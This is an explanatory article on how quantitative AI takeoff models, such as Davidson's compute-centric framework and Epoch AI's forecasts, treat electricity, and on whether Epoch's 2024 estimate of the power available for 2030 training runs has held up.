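# How quantitative AI takeoff models treat energy constraints

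## What is an AI takeoff model, and where could energy enter it?

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how fast artificial intelligence would advance once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to far exceeding human ability. AI runs on computers that need electricity, so a shortage of electricity could slow this progress. Whether it does in a particular model depends on which quantities the equations include. Nearly all models include computation and most include money, but only some include power, the rate at which the computers use electricity.

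### What goes in and what comes out

Modellers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so a three-year takeoff in one model may not be comparable to a three-year takeoff in another. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, though 5% might reflect only a few one-off successes such as automated driving, and by 50% the effects on the world could already be enormous. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses different milestones, including an early one for AI that can replace an AI project's whole coding staff and a late one for superintelligence.

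Davidson's calculation shows the general idea, which is to divide a distance by a speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If only human effort and money pushed AI forward, he estimates that effective compute in the largest training run would grow roughly threefold a year, and covering the distance would take about eight years. His full simulation, in which AI does a growing share of the research, gives about five years on his best guesses. Drawing the uncertain inputs at random gives a median near three years, with a tenth of the draws under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The research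 institute Epoch AI coded the simulation, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a web page where visitors can change the inputs and see the effect on the graphs.

The inputs are mostly guesses about how much compute a given ability needs, how fast spending can rise and how much progress a given amount of research produces. The outputs are paths over time for algorithms, hardware, spending and the share of tasks AI can do. Models differ in how much of the world they cover. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has an imagined planner choose how much to invest in chips and research to maximize consumption over time, and it also outputs economic growth. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated chip research, automated chip production and the automation of the wider economy, and tracks mainly how far AI can automate and accelerate software research.

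### Three feedback loops

In a takeoff model, unlike an ordinary technology forecast, the AI that research produces also does the research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves, and these loops place very different demands on the electricity supply.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, which finds still better algorithms. The main delay is training a new model, which currently takes about three months. The chips stay the same, so the loop can run without more electricity than the existing machines already use.

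In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. This loop has a delay of many months, because factories have to adopt the new designs and then make enough chips to matter. Chips that do more work per joule give more compute from the same electricity supply, but chips that are only cheaper increase the need for power if buyers respond by installing more of them.

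In the chip production loop, more factories make more chips. Davidson and colleagues picture robots building the factories. In models with an economy, AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more hardware. New factories take years to build. Each added chip also needs power, so power demand grows roughly in step with the number of chips, not counting what the mines and factories use.

A loop speeds up over time if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of this, with each loop taken alone, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and they call the numbers very rough. Chip production, the loop with the best odds, also needs the most electricity. Their argument for it is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, "ignoring resource constraints". They add that innovation has historically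 more than made up for scarce raw materials, but it did so over long periods, and a takeoff could be over in a few years.

Energy also sets two of the ultimate ceilings in their account. They estimate that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. Chip technology could improve by about 6 before reaching Landauer's limit, a physical bound on how little energy an irreversible computation can use. Chip production could grow by about 5 using energy captured on Earth, and by 9 more if solar collectors in space captured everything the sun emits. These figures estimate how far growth could eventually go, but the more pressing question for takeoff is how many power stations can be connected in the next three years.

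### From watts to FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and compute is the amount of computation available or used, measured in FLOP or FLOP per year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months, so effective compute can rise steadily even if the hardware performs the same number of operations each year.

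Power is the rate of using electricity, in watts. One watt is one joule of energy per second, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy efficiency is the computation obtained per unit of energy, in FLOP per joule. These quantities fit together in an identity:

training FLOP = power × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × seconds

Power times FLOP per joule gives the operations per second that the machines could perform at full speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Multiplying the full speed by utilisation and by the length of the run gives the total number of operations.

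Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good check because Meta published so much about it. Epoch AI, in an analysis of whether training runs can keep growing until 2030, takes the cluster to be 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 72 days. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.96 for the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.2 for cooling and power distribution, and rounds the result to 1,700 watts. The cluster then needs 27 megawatts. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for each 1,700 watts, its energy efficiency is about 5.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. With an assumed utilisation of 40%:

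2.7 × 10^7 W × 5.9 × 10^11 FLOP/J × 0.4 × 6.2 × 10^6 s ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and measured utilisation of 38 to 43%. The identity's result is therefore within about 5% of the reported compute, and the assumed utilisation of 40% is reasonable.

However, the agreement does not confirm the figure of 1,700 watts, which cancels out because the calculation multiplies by it to get the power and divides by it to get the FLOP per joule. If Epoch had used 1,400 watts, the cluster would have needed 22 megawatts, but the compute would still have been 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The check supports the chip count, the run length and the utilisation, while the wattage rests on Nvidia's server specifications and the allowance for cooling. The FLOP per joule also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as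 many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers that Epoch assumes for Llama, so changing the format can double the compute without using more power.

### Four ways to represent power

Modellers can treat electricity in a few ways, including leaving it out. In the table below, K is the computing capacity in peak FLOP per second, D is the money available for it, h is the capacity per dollar of chips, e is the peak FLOP per joule, and q is the price of supplying one watt over the life of the chips.

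| Representation | In one line | What scarce power does |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | K = h × D | Nothing |
| Cost treatment | K = D / (1/h + q/e) | Makes each unit of compute dearer |
| Growth limit | K ≤ e × P₀ × (1 + g)^t | Ties compute to a supply that starts at P₀ and grows at most at rate g a year |
| Hard cap | K ≤ e × P_max | Ties compute to a fixed supply that no spending can exceed |

Epoch AI expects that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips in a training run will cost around 40% as much as the chips. If a model treats energy as a cost, a given budget will therefore buy 29% less compute than it would if power were free. If compute is growing fourfold a year, the trend Epoch reports for the largest training runs, this causes a delay of about three months, after which growth continues at the same rate.

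The same source gives 10 to 30% a year as an achievable growth rate for the power capacity of US data centres, with 15% as the central case. It also reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by about 28% a year. Once a 15% growth limit binds, compute can grow only about 1.5-fold a year (1.15 × 1.28). It can grow faster temporarily if AI takes a larger share of the total capacity. If power capacity cannot grow at all, compute grows only through efficiency gains and doubles every 2.8 years instead of every six months.

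Developers can partly get around a power cap by training for longer, which reduces the power needed for a given amount of compute. Epoch assumes that scarce power would push them to do so, but thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely, because a developer who waits can start a new run with better algorithms.

The right representation probably depends on the time horizon. Nobody can add a gigawatt within a month, so power acts as a hard cap over short periods. Epoch thinks a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity by planning three to five years ahead, and over that horizon a growth limit or a cost is the better description. Davidson's median takeoff is about that long or somewhat shorter. A takeoff model therefore falls near the point where a hard cap stops being the better description, so the choice of representation is hard to defend as a mere simplification.

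### How watts drop out of a model

A takeoff model can leave out power and still have correct equations. Davidson writes effective compute in the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP. The dollars cancel, the units come out right, and the equation is true of the training run, so checking it line by line won't reveal that power is missing.

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so its omission from a model is also easy to overlook. *GATE* prices an H100 at about $30,000. Running one for nine months uses roughly 11,000 kilowatt-hours, which Epoch estimates would cost $1,800, or 6% of the chip's price. But this comparison assumes the electricity is available to buy, so it doesn't show that a modeller can safely ignore energy.

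A model would need no separate variable for power if its FLOP per dollar responded to the amount of power in use, and if AI companies could buy as much power as they wished at some price. A shortage would then raise the price of power and lower FLOP per dollar. Epoch points out that the second condition may not hold in the United States, where commissions scrutinise what utilities charge, which may limit how far data centres can outbid other customers.

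Implied power is a way to test for the omission. It is the power that a model's compute path would need, and it comes from turning the identity round:

implied power = training FLOP / (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose a model starts from a run like Llama's, at 27 megawatts, and crosses Davidson's gap of 10,000 through algorithms ten times better, chips that give ten times as much compute per dollar, and a hundred times the spending. (The split is illustrative.) The better algorithms need no extra power, which leaves a thousandfold increase in physical compute. A run of the same length would need 2.7 GW if FLOP per joule rose tenfold along with FLOP per dollar, but 9 GW if FLOP per joule rose only threefold. Both results are consistent with the model because it contains no number that could distinguish them.

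The test's weakness is that the energy efficiency has to come from outside the model, so the answer is only as good as that assumption. Readers can compare the implied power, in gigawatts, with what utilities expect to build, but a large figure does not refute the model.

### When one input runs short

A limit on power is a limit on compute, and how much it slows research depends on whether something else can take the place of compute. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For research output Y, made from compute K and research labour L (each measured relative to its starting level):

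Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any lack of compute. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches zero and the function approaches a minimum, in which the scarcer input limits output and adding more of the other doesn't raise it.

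Chips and electricity are close to perfect complements, since neither can produce any computation without the other. When both can run short, the capacity is therefore K = min(h × D, e × P), where P is the power available. Epoch similarly combines its separate limits on training runs by looking for the one that binds first.

Compute and research labour are a harder case, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is about how easily one can replace the other. For tasks across the whole economy, Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. Suppose the same value held for research, with equal weights on compute and labour. If AI then supplied unlimited research labour while compute stayed fixed, output would rise at most fourfold. With an elasticity of one half, it would at most double. With an elasticity of one or more, output would have no ceiling, and a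 fixed supply of electricity would not by itself stop it from growing.

The compute that matters here in Davidson's model is experiment compute, which is used to test research ideas rather than to train or serve finished models. The AI Futures Project describes a similar bottleneck in the last stage of takeoff, when further gains in automated coding help less and less because the automated coders have too little experiment compute to run what they write.

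## How does Epoch AI turn gigawatts into a limit on training runs by 2030?

Many of the power figures above come from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), a forecast Epoch AI published in August 2024. It estimates how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade, given four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays in calculation and communication). It concludes that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, will likely be feasible, and that power will probably be the first limit reached.

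Epoch AI's forecast isn't a takeoff model, because AI does none of the research in it and compute follows a trend regardless of what the AI can do. It matters for takeoff because Epoch AI uses evidence to estimate how many gigawatts one developer could get by a given date, which takeoff modellers usually assume or omit.

### How much power a run in 2030 would need

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a 27-megawatt cluster. Compute in the largest training runs had been growing 4.1-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply Llama's compute by about 5,000, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expects power to grow far less, for three reasons.

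Chips are becoming more efficient, and at the 28% a year noted earlier they would be about four times as efficient by 2030. Developers are also moving to lower precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for another factor of two. (The authors leave out a further switch to 4-bit numbers, which had worked only in research settings.) Finally, training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about seven months. Together:

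27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Longer runs spread the same energy over more days, whereas better chips and lower precision reduce the energy needed. The 2030 run would still use about 600 times as much energy as Llama's. With 72-day runs, developers would need 17 GW, and with seven-month runs at 16-bit precision they would need 11 GW. The seven-month figure conflicts slightly with another part of the analysis, where Epoch expects runs to stay under six months unless hardware or software progress slows. But a six-month run would need nearly 7 GW, so the conflict makes little difference to the power estimate.

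Six gigawatts is a small fraction of the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023, but it is a lot for a single customer. All US data centres together drew around 20 GW, and the largest aluminium smelters, which are among the most energy-intensive industrial sites, use about one gigawatt. Epoch therefore looks separately at how much power a single site and a network of sites could each get.

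### What a single campus could get

A developer can power a campus from a plant next door or from the grid. Amazon had bought a campus beside a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW, about 35 times what Llama's cluster needed. Two utilities challenged the arrangement because they thought it avoided a fair share of grid costs. Only about 27 American plants are larger than 2.5 GW, and their owners have probably already sold much of the output under long-term contracts. Epoch found only two American plants above 3 GW built after 2000, and one of them took about five years from permit to completion. Epoch concludes that no existing or planned plant is likely to supply a campus with more than 3 GW by 2030.

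Epoch AI uses Northern Virginia as a proxy for what the grid could supply. The region is the largest data centre hub in the United States, with nearly 300 data centres and about 5 GW of peak capacity. Its main utility, Dominion, expected data centre load to grow about 10% a year, which would bring the region to around 10 GW by 2030. A single campus is unlikely to get as much power as the whole region. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Reporters had described a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a campus needing up to 5 GW.

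From this, Epoch settles on 1 to 5 GW for a campus in 2030, enough for runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A 5 GW campus could just reach the trend value of 2 × 10^29, but only by training for more than 300 days. In 100 days it would reach about 7 × 10^28. (The largest AI data centre in September 2026 had an estimated 950 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's later tracking.)

### What a network of data centres could get

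A developer can also split one training run across data centres in different regions, drawing on several grids at once. Epoch AI estimates the power available to such a run by starting with the total for all American data centres and narrowing that to the share one run could use.

| | Start | 2030 | How Epoch gets the 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US data centres | 40 GW | 90 GW | Grows 15% a year |
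| Non-AI uses | 37 GW | 60 GW | Grows 8% a year |
| AI data centres | 3 GW | 30 GW | Subtracts non-AI uses from the total |
| Largest training run | 0.027 GW (Llama 3.1) | 8 GW | Takes 26% of AI capacity |

The starting figure of 40 GW is an estimate. American data centres drew a little over 20 GW on average. Experts and Dominion put average use at 40 to 60% of rated capacity, which implies a capacity of 33 to 50 GW. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis give a similar total. The 15% growth rate is a central value among several forecasts. Dominion planned for 10 to 15% and a smaller Virginia utility for 17%, while the bank Goldman Sachs projected 15% for the country. Capacity grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023.

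The 26% is the product of two shares. Google probably held the largest stock of AI chips at the start of 2024, around a third of the total, and Epoch AI assumes that power is divided in the same proportions. It then assumes that the leading company devotes 80% of its capacity to training. It reasons that if training and serving use equal compute in 2029, and training compute then quadruples, four-fifths of the compute in 2030 goes to training and one-fifth to serving the previous year's models. The 80% seems generous, because Epoch AI later estimated that the current split is roughly equal between training, experiments and serving. If a third of the leading company's capacity went to the largest run, the run would get a little over 3 GW instead of 8. A company could still move capacity into training when a large run begins, as Epoch AI envisages, but it would have to take that capacity from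 customers and from experiments, which may be the more valuable use in a takeoff.

New supply also explains little of the growth in the table. Total capacity rises only 2.25-fold, while the power for the largest run rises about 300-fold. Most of this comes from AI's share of data centre capacity growing from 8% to a third, and the largest run's share of AI capacity growing from about 1% to 26%. Neither share can pass 100%. A run that used every American data centre in 2030 would have 11 times the estimated 8 GW, and after that its power could grow only as fast as the supply. So even if the forecast is right about 2030, the same growth rate can't continue for long afterwards without much faster construction.

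Because the estimate subtracts other uses from total capacity, it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, the total in 2030 would be about a quarter lower, but the part left for AI would be nearly two-thirds lower, and the largest run would get about 3 GW. With 30% growth, the largest run would get about 35 GW. Epoch points out that the 60 GW set aside for other uses could also change, because cloud companies could reassign it if AI paid better.

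A network of data centres helps only if the sites can exchange information quickly enough. In the scheme Epoch considers, each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then combine their results before updating the model. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connecting the main American hubs. With two trips per update, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The capacity of the links is a tighter limit, since a single large network switch from 2024 would limit a run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch expects the links to have enough capacity for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030.

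Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests this assumption with a design for a 10 GW cluster, which would use 4,800 kilometres of fibre to join 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States. With current chips, the cluster could carry out a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, and communication would add at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The design uses the plants as a proxy for spare power nearby, but their owners may not be willing or able to sell it. The design is therefore good evidence that developers can pool power across sites, but weaker evidence for any particular number of gigawatts. Spreading a run across sites would also add engineering work and points of failure, so developers would probably build larger campuses first.

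### Where the ranges come from

For each uncertain input, Epoch AI chose a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile, using evidence where available and its own judgement elsewhere. It fitted a probability distribution to these three points, drew values at random many times, and computed the largest possible run for each draw. The largest run's share of AI capacity, for example, ranges from 16 to 40%, and the length of the run from two to nine months. The resulting ranges are 80% intervals, so one draw in ten falls below the range and one in ten above it.

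For each draw, the limit that power places on the run is

max(campus limit, min(distributed power limit, bandwidth limit))

because a developer can choose whichever arrangement permits the larger run, and a network needs both electricity and bandwidth. Distributed power comes out at 2 to 45 GW. The identity between power and FLOP then converts this to compute. With chips four times as efficient as the H100, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 2 GW for two months gives 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and 45 GW for nine months gives 2 × 10^30. These are the ends of the published range.

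The low end of Epoch AI's range combines scarce power with short training runs, and the high end combines plentiful power with long ones. An appendix table lists a correlation of +0.5 between growth in power capacity and the length of training runs, with the explanation that developers will train for longer if power is a large constraint. That explanation implies a negative correlation, since slow growth in power would go with long runs. If Epoch AI used the printed sign, the model's range is wider than the explanation supports. If 2 GW always went with nine-month runs and 45 GW with two-month runs, the range would shrink to between 9 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. The actual effect would be smaller because the correlation is only partial, but the sign affects how seriously to take the lowest and highest figures.

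### Power beside the other three limits

Epoch AI estimates the other limits the same way, by projecting what will be available in 2030 and how large a training run that would allow.

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW across a network | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
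| Latency | Set by delays within the cluster | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Chip production depends mainly on two steps, packaging the processor with its memory and making the fast memory itself. Epoch expects output to grow 30 to 100% a year. Its median estimate is that 100 million H100-equivalents (chips of any generation that together match 100 million H100s in operations per second) would be available for one run, which would permit 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Even at four times the H100's efficiency, those chips would draw more than 40 GW, about five times the central estimate of the power available, so in the median case a developer could obtain far more chips than it could power.

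Data limits a training run because larger models need more text. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, calls for about 20 tokens (word fragments) per model parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP for each token and parameter. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens. Under this rule, that is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters and a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is below the trend value for 2030. Epoch AI raises this limit by adding images and video, whose usefulness for reasoning is uncertain. It leaves out synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves and which could raise the limit a great deal. The estimate for data therefore has the widest range, and data could be the tightest limit if images and video add little.

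Latency matters because a model must process batches of data one after another, and each batch passes through many layers in sequence. Adding chips reduces the time this takes only up to a point. But the resulting limit is at least ten times the trend value, so it has little effect before 2030.

The tightest limit determines the size of the run. Power has the lowest range at both ends, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same as the headline figure. By coincidence, the growth trend also requires this amount. The central supply estimate of 8 GW exceeds the required 6 GW by a third. This margin is thin because the trend requires power for the largest run to grow about 2.4-fold a year, which would use up the extra third in about four months. Since the middle estimate for power equals what the trend requires, there is roughly an even chance that power will fall short.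 Epoch AI's use of the word "likely" therefore depends on its view that the supply estimate is conservative.

### Pricing the power stations

Up to this point, Epoch AI treats power as a hard cap set by the growth that utilities and analysts expect, but elsewhere in the same work it treats power as something a developer can buy.

They price the gas plants that would be needed to run H100 chips. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 if it also captures most of its carbon emissions. Each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts and so requires roughly $1,500 to $4,000 of power station. To this they add the $1,800 of electricity for a nine-month run, rounded to $2,000, which assumes a price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, around double what data centres were paying. Taking the higher construction cost:

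($4,000 + $2,000) / $30,000 = 20% of the price of the chip

The share rises over time because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. Compute per dollar doubles about every two years, and compute per watt about every three. By 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much compute, and each unit of compute would need a quarter of the power, so a dollar's worth of chips would need twice as much power as before. That would double the share to the 40% mentioned earlier.

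The arithmetic is rough. It includes only nine months of electricity, although chips work for years. It also assigns the full cost of a plant to one chip, although the plant will outlast the chip, and adds this to an electricity price that already contains a 100% mark-up on operating costs. Using three years of electricity without the mark-up gives about 27% instead of 20%, so the errors largely offset each other, and the conclusion that power is much cheaper than chips seems safe.

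On this basis, Epoch considers even very large power networks affordable compared with the chips they would serve, as long as supply can expand at today's marginal cost. It adds that going beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. A developer that doubles its budget can double its power under this cost calculation, but still gets 8 GW under the cap.

### Why the authors kept the cap

The authors kept the cap because of time. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, not counting some of the planning and permits. Getting the electricity to a data centre can take much longer. Epoch AI reports that:

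- new transmission lines typically take about ten years and often meet political opposition;
- new power plants wait about five years on average for a connection to the grid;
- large transformers can take up to two years to arrive.

More gas plants would also require more drilling and new pipelines. NextEra's chief executive thought pipelines would be an obstacle and favoured renewable energy, while a former US energy secretary expected data centres to depend heavily on fossil fuels. Climate commitments could limit the use of gas too. At the time, the American government aimed for carbon-free electricity by 2035, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had promised to become carbon neutral by 2030. Developers could meet such promises with gas plants that capture their emissions, but nobody had tested this at scale. Nuclear plants take longer to build than gas plants, averaging six to eight years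 worldwide, and the most recent American one took about 14.

These delays are real, but they don't directly support a figure of 90 GW. Epoch AI's researchers don't calculate how much capacity could get through the queues and permits by 2030. They argue that expansion beyond the forecasts is uncertain, and then "conservatively assume" that it won't happen. This is sensible for their question of whether the trend in compute can continue, because a trend that fits under a low estimate of supply also fits under a higher one. But a takeoff modeller who uses the same figure as a ceiling is asking how far AI could go at most, and a low estimate of supply isn't cautious for that purpose.

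Epoch AI ranks power as the constraint most likely to limit training runs first, but considers it probably easier to expand than chip manufacturing, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has expanded on this scale before. Power ranks first partly because Epoch AI limits its estimate of available power to what utilities already expected.

### Is expected supply a fair measure of feasible supply?

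Epoch AI acknowledges that it estimates feasible growth from projections of actual growth, and calls the result "arguably conservative". How conservative it is depends on what the forecasters were measuring.

The sources for the 15% growth rate mostly measured demand. One is *Powering Intelligence* (2024), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation. In its scenarios, data centre electricity use grows by between 3.7 and 15% a year. According to The Well News' *Study Finds Data Center Electricity Use Could Double by 2030*, the lowest scenario combines limited public use of AI with large gains in efficiency, and the highest combines rapid expansion of AI with smaller gains. The 15% is therefore an estimate of how fast demand would grow if AI spread quickly, not of the most that power companies could deliver.

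Forecasts of American peak demand have also risen too quickly to reflect growth in the country's ability to build power stations. According to Utility Dive, which covers the electricity industry, forecasts of five-year growth rose from 23 GW in 2022 to 39 GW in 2023 and 67 GW in 2024. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) puts the next figure at 166 GW. The forecasts grew sevenfold in three years because forecasters changed their minds about how much electricity customers would ask for. If Epoch had made the same calculation in 2022 or 2025, it would have started from very different forecasts.

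The United States has also added power capacity faster than the cap implies. Its gas capacity grew by a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. Six years at that pace would provide 150 GW, three times the growth in data centre capacity that Epoch expects. Some of the new plants would have to serve other customers or stand in reserve, so this comparison somewhat overstates how much data centres could grow. Even so, 50 GW seems unlikely to be close to a physical maximum.

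Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), an opinion piece by four of its researchers, makes a stronger case against the cap. They argue that American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did. Their evidence is that electricity prices hardly rose after inflation over the last twenty years, which would be surprising if customers had wanted power and couldn't get it. They think the country can probably supply 100 GW for AI by 2030, and that power shortages will delay data centres by months instead of years. Flat prices show that supply wasn't holding demand back, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the industry can speed up, since manufacturers and builders that have seen little growth for decades may have few spare factories and workers.

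Epoch AI lists several sources of extra power. Two of the three largest gas turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 GW of capacity by 2030. American customers brought in about 20 to 40% of these companies' revenue, so if turbines followed the same split, 40 to 80 GW would go to the United States for all uses, including AI. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW over five years, which Epoch AI counts as 40 GW of dependable supply because the sun doesn't always shine.

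The largest item requires almost no construction. Grid operators build for the hottest afternoons, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A study that Epoch AI cites found that the existing grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if the centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts concentrated in the hours of greatest demand, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. Both figures are more than double the 30 GW that the 2024 forecast allows for AI. But nobody has tried this at close to that scale, and technology companies have objected to a plan by the largest American grid operator that could have made such cuts compulsory. The estimate therefore supports the view that the cap depends on rules and contracts, but it is weaker evidence that 76 GW is readily available.

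A forecast can also be too high. Developers waiting to connect new plants to the American grid had proposed 1,480 GW in total, more than all existing capacity, but they withdraw most such projects before building them. Planned data centres can fall through too, and in the low scenario in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), only a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. Nor can a developer assume it will get power just because a utility expects to supply new customers. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more were taking over 55 months to process, and its researchers knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt without the grid.

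Other analysts treat forecasts as limits too. IFP, an American think tank, compares possible growth of more than 130 GW in AI data centres' worldwide power demand with forecast growth of 30 GW in American generation, and identifies power as the main technological barrier to building in the United States. The comparison is a useful warning about what happens if nobody changes plans, but it has the same weakness as Epoch's cap, because the 30 GW forecast could rise once AI companies start paying for power plants. The 2024 cap also covers only one country. Epoch notes that Chinese companies installed over a terawatt of capacity in the previous decade and that power is easier to secure in the United Arab Emirates, so a developer could train elsewhere if its government allowed it.

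Whether developers can exceed the cap by 2030 therefore depends largely on when they commit their money. Epoch estimates that the extra power it considers possible takes three to five years of planning. By that estimate, a developer that ordered power stations in August 2024 could have had them between 2027 and 2029, in time to exceed the cap by 2030, but one that waited until 2028 probably couldn't.

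The forecasters also assumed that AI would grow quickly but remain an ordinary industry. In the same analysis, Epoch AI argues that AI able to replace most human labour could justify trillions of dollars of investment, including in energy. The model allows for this only slightly, through a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data centre power. If a takeoff caught power companies by surprise, the cap would be roughly right for the first year or two of the takeoff, because the plants opening then would have been ordered before it began.

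## Have Epoch's power estimates held up since 2024?

In August 2024, Sevilla et al. expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 6 GW and to have about 8 GW available, and they thought power would probably be the first limit. Two years of construction and several newer forecasts now allow a partial check. Most of the newer forecasts also come from Epoch AI and extend the same trends, so their agreement with the 2024 figures is only weak confirmation. Construction is better evidence, although it covers only about a third of the period to 2030.

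### Newer forecasts of demand

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI co-wrote, puts the largest run in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. The method is the same as in 2024, but with compute growing 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 33 to 52% and run length 10 to 20%. Taking the middle of each range:

4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

Power for the largest run therefore grows about 2.6-fold a year, and randomly sampling the three rates gives an 80% interval of 2.2 to 2.9. From about 100 MW in early 2025, power would reach about 9 GW around the beginning of 2030 at the central rate, 4 GW at the low end of the interval, and 16 GW at the high end.

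The 2024 calculation used almost the same growth rate, 2.4-fold a year, so most of the increase comes from the starting point. At that rate, power would have grown from Llama 3.1's 27 MW to about 40 MW by early 2025. By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at Colossus, a Memphis site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. Llama 3.1 was a low starting point because it used only about twice as much compute as GPT-4 had 16 months earlier. Grok 3 came just under two years after GPT-4 and used 20 times as much compute. That is slightly more than fourfold growth a year, so compute had stayed on the trend that Llama 3.1 fell below.

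EPRI and Epoch AI don't assess whether anyone could supply 4 to 16 GW. They also treat the growth rates as independent. If training runs stop getting longer, their formula gives a higher power estimate, but developers might accept less compute instead. They therefore also extrapolate from the historical growth in power itself, 2.2-fold a year, which gives the low end of the range.

The white paper projects that US AI capacity will grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW worldwide plausible by then. These totals are extrapolated from chip production, company spending and third-party estimates of data centre growth. They are not directly comparable with the 2024 figure of 30 GW for American AI, which was an estimate of power supply.

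*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The performance of the leading system doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Its power requirement doubled every year, and continuing that trend gives 9 GW in June 2030. A rough check gives a similar figure. xAI expected Colossus to draw 300 MW by late 2025, and five doublings of that make 9.6 GW.

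Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, is more cautious. It projects that power for frontier AI, including serving finished models, will grow 2.1-fold a year, and that the energy use of all AI will grow 1.6-fold a year. The summary gives AI data centres' share of world electricity demand as 1.2% in one passage and 2% or more in another. World demand averages about 3,500 GW, so these shares are roughly 40 and 70 GW. If 100 GW of AI capacity ran at 60% on average, it would use 60 GW, which is closer to the higher share.

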